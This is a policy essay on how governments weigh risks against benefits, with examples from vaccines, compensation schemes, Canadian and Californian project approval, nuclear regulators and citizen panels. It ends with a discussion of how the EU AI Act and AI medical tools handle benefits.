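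James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, worries that a purely *ex ante* view may recommend the same things as cost-benefit analysis. The two agree in Frick's case of the children, where everyone has the same prospects, but not in the case of the plant, where the risk falls on a separate group. Defenders of the view still have to decide at what point to assess people's prospects. Before a lottery picks the site, every resident expects to gain from the plant, so nobody has grounds to object. Once the site is known, a thousand people have grounds to object, although the plant and the number of expected deaths haven't changed. That seems a serious weakness, because a government could avoid objections by passing its rules before it names a site.

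Some philosophers, such as Suikkanen in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would combine the two views by counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with. The dead neighbours would then probably have a stronger objection than the ten water-drinkers, whose risk was only ever slightly raised. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the related conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that the *ex ante* view fits most people's intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

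Endörfer's own objection to the *ex ante* view concerns compensation. Suppose $500,000 would make up for a severe injury from falling debris. The airlines could pay that to each victim, or pay 50 cents in advance to everyone under the flight paths. Before anyone is hurt, the two offers are worth the same, so on the *ex ante* view nobody has a reason to insist on the $500,000. But it would be callous to refuse further compensation to a farmer who has lost an arm because he has already received 50 cents.

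The objection is weaker for the plant. Paying each neighbour $40,000 a year costs the same in total as paying $10 million to the family of each neighbour who dies. But only the payment in advance reaches the person who bears the risk, and $40,000 is enough to help somebody move away.

### AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine

With a vaccine, most of the people who bear the risk also benefit, so reviewers can do the sum separately for each group. In spring 2021 British regulators found that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine occasionally caused blood clots together with a low platelet count. By the end of March they knew of 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge worked out what this meant for each age group when infections were low, at about 2 new cases a day per 10,000 people. Its figures are for every 100,000 people vaccinated,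 over 16 weeks:

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious harms from clots |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

If the five groups were the same size, vaccinating all of them would prevent about 34 admissions for every 3 serious harms. People in their twenties would be slightly worse off on average, even though the total looks excellent. A reviewer who used only the total would not see this, or that leaving out this group could improve the overall balance of benefits and harms.

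The AstraZeneca vaccine could cause blood clots, and on April 7, 2021, Britain's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 get a different vaccine if one was available. In May they extended the advice to people under 40, although the AstraZeneca vaccine prevented more than three times as much harm as it caused for people in their thirties. Britain had the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines by then, so the relevant comparison was with a vaccine that didn't cause these clots, not with going unvaccinated.

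The table also leaves out the infections that vaccination prevents in other people. Counting them would have strengthened the case for vaccinating people in their twenties, but it would also have meant asking the young to accept a small net risk to protect the old. The plant's neighbours also bear a risk for the benefit of others, but the risk to the young would have been milder and, unlike the neighbours, they could have refused it.

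The balance depended on how common the virus was. When infections were three times as common, the Winton Centre's estimate for people in their twenties rose to 2.2 admissions prevented, twice the harm. Australia had almost no Covid-19 in early 2021, and its advisers preferred Pfizer for people under 50 and, from June, for people under 60. In July, when an outbreak was spreading in Sydney and Pfizer was scarce, they urged all adults there to consider any vaccine they could get, including AstraZeneca's.

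### The rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which part of a baby's bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. US health officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and in October the manufacturer withdrew it. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

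At the time, rotavirus killed perhaps only 20 to 40 American children a year, because hospitals could treat the dehydration. Worldwide, it killed about 440,000 children a year by a 2003 estimate, nearly all in poor countries, and roughly 1 child in 293 died of it before the age of five.

If a poor country had vaccinated a million infants and the vaccine had prevented only half of the rotavirus deaths, it would have saved about 1,700 children. It would also have caused about 100 blocked bowels. Even if there had been no surgeons and all of those babies had died, the vaccine would have saved 17 times as many children as it killed. Without the vaccine, rotavirus would have killed 5 to 10 of a million infants in the United States and put about 12,500 in hospital.

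Even in America, the vaccine's total benefits may have outweighed its risks. But withdrawing it was defensible for American children, because the illness was treatable, parents were giving the vaccine to healthy babies, and officials could reasonably fear that a scare would put people off other vaccines.

The American decision did not legally bind other countries. But at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2000, representatives of developing countries explained that their governments could hardly give children RotaShield when the United States had judged it too dangerous for its own. The manufacturer did not keep selling it elsewhere. Replacement vaccines reached the market from 2004, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each, and the WHO recommended them for all countries in 2009. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk in the meantime and prevented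 half the deaths among them, it would have saved about 22,000 lives a year. The replacements also cause intussusception, in 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 American infants, a risk the United States has accepted.

The children who would have gained most had no part in the American review, and their own governments worried about appearing to accept a lower standard. That worry made sense politically, but a vaccine whose risks outweigh its benefits in Boston can still be well worth using in Dhaka.

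### Consent in medical research

Medical research has the most developed protection for people who bear risks for others. After Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent essential. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 by requiring institutions that receive federal research money to have ethics boards, known as institutional review boards.

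Under the US rules, a board has to check that researchers have minimised the risks, that participants will give informed consent, and that the risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board can therefore weigh benefits to strangers against risks to participants, but only if the participants have agreed to take part. The rules are stricter for children, who can't consent, and in effect come close to limiting individual risk. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, a local board can approve it only if the risk is minimal or a minor increase over minimal.

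Individual consent, as used in medical trials, doesn't transfer easily to the plant. If one patient in a thousand refuses to join a trial, the researchers go on with 999. The fumes reach all the neighbours or none, so if each had to consent, one refusal would stop the plant, and the last person to sign could ask for almost any price.

Ethics review can also lead to wrongful refusals. In Michigan, intensive care units cut bloodstream infections by up to two-thirds after staff adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters, which included washing their hands. The checklist put nobody at new risk, but in 2007 federal officials objected that the researchers had collected data without proper ethics approval and consent. The researchers stopped collecting data until the officials relented in early 2008, and hospitals elsewhere that had planned to copy the project had to wait.

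### Paying the neighbours

Some governments have tried to turn the compensation test into an actual payment. A 1980 Massachusetts law required developers of hazardous-waste plants to negotiate compensation with the host town. More than a decade later, nobody had built a plant under it.

An offer of money can change how people see a request to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was the likely site for a nuclear waste store. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the interviewers offered each resident several thousand francs a year, acceptance fell to about 25 percent, and raising the offer changed very few minds. Some people who would have accepted the store as a duty to the country apparently saw the payment as a bribe, or as a sign that the risk was larger than they had thought.

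South Korea did better by letting towns compete. In 2005, four of them held referendums on hosting a store for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste in return for about 300 billion won (roughly $300 million) and other benefits. The government chose Gyeongju, which had the highest vote in favour, at almost 90 percent. The competition showed that the town wanted the deal at that price, which no official's estimate could have done. But a citywide vote may not reflect the views of the people who live nearest the site. If the plant's thousand neighbours lived in a city of 250,000 that voted on an annual payment of $40 million shared equally, each resident would get $160 a year, and the neighbours would be outvoted and lose most of the money.

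### Weighting by income

Governments can also leave compensation aside and count losses to poorer people more heavily. An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so economists have proposed multiplying each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging its own proposals, gives the formula

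weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

The incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up. The exponent, 1.3, is an estimate of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

The result can depend heavily on that number. Suppose the plant killed nobody but lowered the value of the neighbours' homes by $40 million, while people with average incomes gained $100 million. Suppose also that the neighbours have half the national median income. At 1.3, their weight is 2.46, so their loss counts as $98 million and the plant just passes. US guidance issued in 2023 used 1.4, which gives a weight of 2.64 and a loss of $106 million, so the plant fails. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the same quantity, which would give a loss of $80 million. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility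 of Income Among Individuals* that there is no objective way to compare different people's wellbeing, so officials have to choose weights by judgement. He adds that the weights should probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left.

The US guidance did not apply its weights to deaths. Agencies already use the same value for every life, which favours poorer people because they would usually pay less for a small improvement in safety. The weights would have affected costs, property and income. With a median household income of $75,000, a dollar to a household on $25,000 would have counted as $4.66, and a dollar to one on $1 million as less than 3 cents.

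Many economists disliked the proposed weights, and all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them. One objection is that the weights justify wasteful projects. Under the 2023 formula, an agency could spend up to $116,000 to save a $25,000 house belonging to a household on $25,000 a year, even though the owner would much rather have $70,000 in cash. This objection holds if the owner can get the cash, but it is weaker in the more usual case, where the choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the weights as a way to make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it.

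The U.S. government used distributional weights only briefly. The 2023 guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A White House executive order (2025) soon ended that. Under the restored 2003 text, agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the main calculation. Cordes, one of the experts who reviewed the 2023 draft, still argues for an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

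Britain has kept its weights, but under the new edition of the guide that HM Treasury issued in February 2026, officials who choose to apply the formula must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. A minister looking at the plant would see a loss of $40 million next to a loss of $98 million and have to decide which to use. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) discusses another difficulty with weighting, that benefits can pass from one market into another. If a faster train line to a poor district pushes up rents there, landlords get part of the gain, and officials who weighted all of it as income for the tenants would overstate the tenants' benefit.

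## Who should do the weighing

In Britain, a minister chooses between the weighted and unweighted figures. In other systems, a panel, a city council or a regulator would make that choice, and each has its own reasons to prefer one answer. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the facts | Who weighs | Who decides | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory office (US Office of Technology Assessment) | The office's staff and contractors | Legislators | Legislators | Nothing |
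| Panel reporting to ministers (Canada) | The developer, with a panel or agency checking | The panel, then ministers | Ministers | A list of factors to consider, and a duty to give reasons |
| Split procedure (California) | The approving body, often through consultants | The approving body | The approving body | A duty to reduce harm, then to justify the rest in writing |
| Independent regulator (Canada's nuclear safety commission) | The applicant, with the regulator's staff checking | The regulator, if the law lets it count benefits | The regulator | Its statute, the courts and sometimes ministers |

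### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, most of the experts who told the US Congress about a new technology worked for the agencies that wanted money to develop it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get advice of its own. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* required the office to give early warning of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies and compare them with the impacts of alternatives.

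A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The board and committee chairmen could ask for studies. Ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies formed an advisory council. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The finished report estimated benefits and harms and set out options without recommending one, which left the weighing to Congress.

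Splitting the board evenly between the parties did not keep politics out of the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working there. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights.

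In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gibbons picked three analysts to review the paper. They advised him not to withdraw it, and he didn't. The Federation treats this as the moment the office proved its independence. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the three analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 the conservative senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Balanced control could show that the procedure was fair, but people could still reject a finding they disliked.

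Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the office the next year. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the closure would save $22 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs. Supporters of closure argued that other congressional agencies and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Members had also complained for years that the office's reports, which often took two years, arrived after the votes. A press report in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes Gibbons's explanation: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one". The Federation similarly explains that too few members ever used the office.

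Cost is a weak reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions one study that helped the government save more than $500 million, enough to run the office for over twenty years at its 1995 budget. Congress could close it because no law or permit depended on its work. That also protected it from capture, since companies had little to gain by influencing an office that approved nothing. Its slowness made its advice less useful but didn't delay anyone's product.

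Sclove (2010) makes a better criticism in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a report for the Wilson Center. He argues that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity. It routinely looked at economic growth, for example, but seldom at whether a technology made work more satisfying or weakened local communities. Even when politicians do the final weighing, the reviewers' values still affect the result, because the reviewers choose which effects to assess.

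European parliaments copied the idea and mostly kept it. Britain's Parliament has had an office since 1989, best known for briefings of a few pages. An outside research institute has run the German parliament's office since 1990. Denmark's board was among the most admired, but the government withdrew its core funding in 2011 and the board had to become a private foundation.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over some of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, when it set up a dedicated team. By March 2025 the team had published 32 more, and it gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024 alone, according to EPTA's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO describes policy options for promoting a technology as well as for regulating it. The consultations probably do more than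 another long report would to address the old complaint that assessments arrive too late.

Belonging to a larger agency only partly protects the team. In June 2025, House appropriators voted to cut GAO's budget by nearly half, as Defense Daily's *House Appropriations Panel Seeks To Slash GAO funding* reported. The final budget did not include the cut.

A bill to revive Congress's old technology office appeared in October 2026. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. Two weeks is enough to summarise what people already know about a technology, but not to make a new estimate of its benefits. Staff borrowed from an industry may know it well, but they would soon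 return to it, which could bias their judgement. The bill sets no budget, and similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance.

### Canada: a panel advises and ministers decide

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 covers large projects such as mines, dams and pipelines. The developer writes most of the first assessment. A federal agency, or for some projects an independent panel, then reviews it and reports on the positive and negative consequences for the environment, health, society and the economy. The reviewers also consider whether the project is needed and what alternatives exist. Torys' *The Supreme Court finds the Impact Assessment Act unconstitutional* (2023) explains that the environment minister or the cabinet then decided whether the project's effects were in the public interest.

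The Frontier oil sands mine in Alberta went through a similar process under the previous law. Teck Resources, a mining company, applied in 2011 to build it. A panel set up by the federal and Alberta governments reported in July 2019 that the mine would probably do significant harm to wetlands, old-growth forest and Indigenous people's use of the land. The panel still concluded that the mine was in the public interest, because it would create about 7,000 construction jobs and bring in more than C$70 billion in government revenue over four decades.

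Those figures came from Teck, which assumed that oil would sell for about US$95 a barrel. The price in 2019 was under $60. At that price, the royalties would have been much smaller, and Teck might never have built the mine. The panel was independent of Teck, but it was much better equipped to test claims about wetlands than claims about oil prices. A reviewer that has to rely on the developer's figures for the benefits is not fully independent.

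Teck withdrew in February 2020, days before the cabinet was due to decide, and blamed the unresolved national argument over climate policy. The review had lasted almost eight years, although Teck had revised its plans during that time. Ministers still faced the political argument after the panel made its recommendation, and nobody learned how they would have weighed the mine's benefits and risks.

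The 2019 act met a different objection. In October 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada concluded, five to two, that the part covering these large projects was unconstitutional. The court's *Case in Brief* (2023) gives two reasons. The act did not base decisions mainly on effects that fall under federal power, such as damage to fisheries, and it defined those effects too broadly. Provinces control most of their natural resources, so a federal minister who weighs all of a mine's benefits and harms is judging the mine as a whole, which is largely the province's job.

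Parliament amended the act in June 2024. Ministers must now find that the harm within federal jurisdiction is likely to be significant before they ask whether the public interest justifies it. They can therefore approve a project that significantly harms a fishery if they find that its benefits justify the harm, but they can't reject a project for lacking benefits if its federal harm is slight. Only the province could refuse a mine that had no benefits and did modest damage.

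### Approving first and assessing afterwards

Canada went much further. The Building Canada Act, part of the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-5* (2025), lets the cabinet list a project as being in the national interest. The cabinet may consider any factor it thinks relevant. The act suggests five, including economic benefits, national security and the interests of Indigenous peoples, but not damage to land or water. Once a project is listed, the law treats the findings needed for most federal permits as already made in its favour. Officials still carry out an impact assessment, but it mainly affects the conditions the developer must meet.

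The federal cabinet listed its first project on October 1, 2026, a pipeline that would carry a million barrels of oil a day about 1,250 kilometres from Alberta to a port near Vancouver. In the order, printed in the Canada Gazette (2026), the cabinet said it had considered the harm to land and sea and found that the "potential benefits of the project outweigh its potential impacts". It reached that conclusion before the main federal assessment. Of the pipeline's three backers, one belongs to Alberta and another, Trans Mountain Corporation, belongs to the federal government, so the cabinet is judging a project that it also promotes.

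The new procedure should be quicker. The government wants the federal approvals finished by September 1, 2027, a timeline that the law professor David Wright calls unprecedented in modern times for a project of this size (Wright (2026), in *Experimental Deregulation*). He expects the permits and the duty to consult Indigenous communities to be much harder than listing the project. An early commitment could also prove expensive if the assessment finds a serious problem. The cabinet can still remove a project from the list, but only until the minister issues the permit, and ministers who have publicly backed a pipeline will be reluctant to remove it.

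The act does make it clear who is responsible. At least 30 days before issuing the permit, the minister must publish the studies, the advice from federal departments, the reasons for rejecting any of it and the risks of doing so. Two independent regulators also keep a veto. The minister can't approve a nuclear project or a pipeline until the relevant regulator confirms that this won't compromise people's safety. The cabinet can therefore accept damage to a river for the sake of economic growth, but not the risk of an explosion. This division is reasonable because engineers are better placed to judge the risk of an explosion than the value of a river.

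### California: the override in writing

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 applies to projects that state and local bodies carry out or approve. If a project may cause significant harm, the public body in charge must prepare an environmental impact report and adopt any feasible measures that would substantially reduce the harm. If significant harm remains, it can approve the project only by adopting a "statement of overriding considerations", which names the benefits and explains why they outweigh the harm. Evidence must support the statement, and opponents can challenge it in court.

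Suppose a city council wanted to approve the disinfectant plant that saves ten lives a year across the state and kills four neighbours. It would first have to consider fitting filters to the chimney or buying the neighbours' houses. If neither was feasible, the council members would have to sign a document stating that the ten lives outweighed the four. Neighbours could quote it at the next election, but if most of them lived just outside the city, they would have no vote.

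An agency must reduce harm before it weighs harm against benefits, and courts enforce this duty. California State University wanted to expand its campus at a former army base near the city of Marina. Its trustees acknowledged that this would overload local roads and other services, but said they had no legal power to pay for improvements outside the campus. They approved the plan because of its educational benefits. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that benefits can't excuse harm that an agency could feasibly prevent, and that the trustees were wrong about their powers.

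Courts check the baseline too. In 2007 a state appeals court rejected Fresno's report on a shopping centre because the city had compared the centre's traffic with that of an office development the zoning would have allowed. The site was vacant, so the comparison made the added traffic look much smaller than it was.

Judges rarely question the weighing itself. If there is some evidence for the jobs or housing a city claims, they let the city decide whether these are worth the harm. A city that wants the sales tax from a shopping centre is hardly neutral, and the developer usually pays the consultants who prepare the report. The written statement makes officials accountable, but it doesn't provide an independent review of the benefits.

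The statement also cannot override harms that the report has not examined. In 2021 the University of California approved homes for about 1,100 students and 125 formerly homeless people on People's Park in Berkeley. Neighbours sued, and in February 2023 an appeals court found that the university should have studied the noise that students might make. Because it had not, the university could not argue that the homes were worth some noise. The legislature had to change the law before the state's Supreme Court let the project go ahead in June 2024.

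Cases like this helped persuade politicians to exempt whole classes of project. In June 2025 California exempted much new housing on sites of up to 20 acres in built-up areas, provided it fits local planning rules. It also exempted day-care centres, rural clinics, food banks and advanced manufacturing on industrial land. In effect, the legislature weighed the benefits once for each class of project.

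This makes good sense for housing. One block of flats in a city is much like another, and people who can't find a home there often drive in from further away. It is harder to defend for advanced manufacturing. That category includes chip factories, and early chip factories in Silicon Valley leaked solvents into the groundwater. Factories still need air and water permits, but no council will have to explain in writing why a particular factory is worth the risk.

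### Regulators who decide, and ministers who overrule them

A regulator with the power to decide can be quicker and more consistent than a cabinet, and it does not face elections. Australia's gene technology law bars anyone from telling its regulator whether to grant a particular licence. New Zealand's 1996 act gives politicians more influence, because the environment minister can take over an application with significant effects. A stalled gene technology bill would replace that act for modified organisms.

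Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. In 2012 Japan created a separate regulator with stricter rules. Ten years later, most of the country's reactors had still not restarted, partly because of the new reviews and partly because of lawsuits and local opposition. Meanwhile Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which the safety regulator had no duty to take into account.

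Canada had a sharper dispute over the same gap. In November 2007, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission found that two cooling pumps at the Chalk River reactor in Ontario were not connected to an emergency power supply, as the reactor's licence required them to be. The operator kept the reactor shut. Chalk River made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that doctors use to detect cancer and heart disease, and hospitals soon began to cancel scans.

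The commission's job was safety, so its president, Linda Keen, would not weigh the patients' needs against the risk from the missing connection. She later told MPs that the yearly risk of damage to the fuel was about 1 in 1,000, compared with an international standard of 1 in a million. In December Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days without the commission's approval. In January 2008 the government dismissed Keen as president, the night before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee.

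The emergency law was defensible. Isotopes decay within days, so nobody could stockpile them, and an official whose legal duty covers only safety is the wrong person to weigh cancelled scans against the risk of an accident. Elected MPs did so in public and took responsibility for a risk that lasted four months. The dismissal is much harder to defend, because it showed every later president that an unwelcome safety decision could get them dismissed. The government also owned the company that ran the reactor, so it was punishing the official who had inspected its own property.

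Ministers can also claim to be weighing risks when they are worried about votes. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped the FDA from letting girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that her decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. She had at least overruled the agency in public, so the judge could review her decision. If she had privately persuaded its officials to refuse, the refusal would have looked to him like the agency's own caution.

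Australians have recently argued over whether to give such decisions to a regulator. Their government proposed an independent environment agency that would decide on projects, but mining interests and the premier of Western Australia objected, and the plan stalled. When parliament did create an agency in November 2025, the environment minister kept the final say on approvals. Voters can remove a minister, which is a good reason for the arrangement, but it also lets lobbyists for a mine focus on one person.

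### Citizen panels

The people who benefit from a technology and the people who bear its risks may both distrust officials. Denmark's technology board tried to address this in the late 1980s with the consensus conference. It recruited about 15 ordinary people who roughly reflected the population, gave them reading and time for discussion, and let them question experts in public. The panel then presented its conclusions in the parliament building. According to Issues in Science and Technology, early conferences influenced parliament's decisions to limit genetic screening by employers and insurers and to exclude genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme.

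Panels are also fairly quick, usually taking 2 to 12 months. A large American panel in 2008 on technologies that might enhance human abilities cost about $500,000, less than a typical OTA study. Seventy-four people in six states met for two weekends and took part in nine online sessions. The share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, or by about 12 people.

Deliberation can also make people more favorable to a technology. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to scrap two partly built nuclear reactors, but in 2017 he let a panel of 471 randomly chosen citizens decide whether to finish them. At the start, about 37 percent of those surveyed wanted to finish the reactors and many were undecided. After a month of study and a weekend of debate, almost 60 percent of the panel wanted to finish them. A majority also wanted the country to rely less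 on nuclear power. Moon accepted both conclusions, and construction had been paused for only about three months. It is hard to suspect the government of rigging a result that went against its own promise.

A random panel is a poor way to hear from people who bear an unusual risk. If the disinfectant plant serves ten million people and endangers a thousand neighbours, a random panel of 471 has only about a 1 in 20 chance of including any of them. Organisers could reserve 40 seats for neighbours, but the other 431 members could still outvote them. Panels are better for finding out what the public would think if it had time to study a question than for protecting a minority.

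An inquiry can go to that minority instead. When companies wanted to build a gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley in northern Canada in the 1970s, the government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine its effects. He held hearings in 35 northern communities, where nearly a thousand people spoke, many of them in Indigenous languages. Hunters described where they trapped, fished and buried their dead on land that engineers had called an empty frontier. In 1977 Berger recommended waiting ten years so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims, and the project stopped.

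By the early 2000s several groups had settled their claims, and some Indigenous leaders supported a new version of the pipeline in which their communities could own up to a third. Regulators approved it in 2010, after more than five years of review. By then gas was much cheaper, and in 2017 the companies abandoned the project.

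## Risks and benefits in the review of AI systems

The Mackenzie Valley pipeline needed a permit, so Berger could recommend against granting one. A company that has trained a new AI model can usually sell it without anyone's approval, and the people who decide whether that is wise mostly work for the company. Governments have begun to require reviews of AI, and they have to choose among the same tests as they did for chemicals and reactors.

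The European Union's AI Act deals mostly with risks. The United Nations has set up a panel of scientists to assess AI's opportunities as well, and some lawyers argue that judging whether an AI system's risk is acceptable requires considering its benefits to people. Fewer people want proof of benefit before a system is released. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed something close to this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), in which a federal agency would keep some algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective.

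Hundreds of hospitals in the United States used a tool from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. The tool did not injure patients directly, so a reviewer who looked only for harm could easily have approved it. It wasted time and gave false reassurance, and a reviewer would notice those problems mainly by asking whether the tool helped.

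### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare payments. Chatbots must tell people they are machines, and most other uses face few rules.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out the central duty for high-risk systems. A developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The article doesn't require the developer to assess the system's benefits. In most cases the developer also certifies its own compliance.

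Public bodies that use high-risk systems must make their own assessment, as must banks and insurers that use AI to judge credit or to price life and health cover. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if it causes harm, but they don't have to describe its benefits.

Few companies have had to do any of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which also cover only risks. They must test their models, and assess and reduce "systemic"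 risks such as large-scale cyberattacks.

Benefits matter at a few points in the Act. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must look at how large and how likely the benefits are. Police who want to use live facial recognition must consider how much harm would follow if they didn't use it. To protect life and health, national authorities can also let a system into service before its checks are complete. Benefits can therefore affect which systems are reviewed and when officials may postpone a review, but they have no stated role in the review itself.

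### Whether "acceptable" can leave benefits out

While the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised the Commission's draft of Article 9, which required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission had taken that phrase from EU law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risks "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", but left the definition out of the draft.

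The definition matters because a developer can nearly always make a system safer by making it less useful. Surgeons cut tissue with electrical instruments. Turning the current down far enough would prevent burns, but the instrument would no longer cut, so device law doesn't require it. Likewise, an AI system that sorts patients in an emergency department makes fewer mistakes if it refers every doubtful case to a doctor. But if it refers nearly every case, it doesn't shorten waiting times.

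In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that let medical device makers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk, and a revised version ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when a risk had been reduced enough. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so companies still weighed costs but reviewers could no longer see how.

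Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that weighing risks against benefits has dangers. A company that compares its own costs with other people's rights has an obvious interest in the result, and engineers have no special authority to make that comparison. They also accept that a blunt rule at least warns careless developers. But they reply that such a rule doesn't remove the judgement, because developers would stop taking precautions where industry practice stops, and industry practice can change for bad reasons. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather make developers take every precaution whose burden isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk, which is the British rule for dangerous workplaces, and give regulators and affected people a say in applying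 it.

The final Act adopted the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but not Parliament's proposal that developers weigh precautions against a system's potential benefits, so most of the criticism still applies.

The AI uses that could bring the most benefit are often those the EU AI Act treats as risky, because benefit and risk both depend on how much is at stake. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, classify each under the Act, and match it to the UN's development goals. The model rated 80 of them high-risk, and many of those served goals such as better health or less inequality. This is weak evidence about benefits, since a use that serves a goal on paper may achieve nothing in practice. Human checkers agreed with over 85 percent of the model's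 answers, but they did not test whether the uses would achieve those goals.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers can measure the benefit of AI that does one job much as they measure a drug's. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women randomly assigned half of them to a different system, in which software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-scoring scans and two read the high-scoring ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

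*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results in January. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

Even here, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Screening detected 338 cancers in the group with AI and 262 in the other group. Another 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other received a diagnosis between screenings, a 12 percent difference that could be due to chance. In total, the AI group had 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the extra ones were probably early cancers that the next screening would have caught. Others may have been growths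 that would never have harmed anybody, and finding those leads to needless surgery. Both kinds raise the detection rate, so only a comparison of deaths over many years can show how much each contributed.

A reviewer can still compare the software with the usual two radiologists. The women who risk a missed tumour or a false alarm also stand to gain from early treatment, and a hospital that is unhappy with the results can go back to the old system. In Europe, such software counts as a medical device, so its maker already has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

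### When one model has thousands of uses

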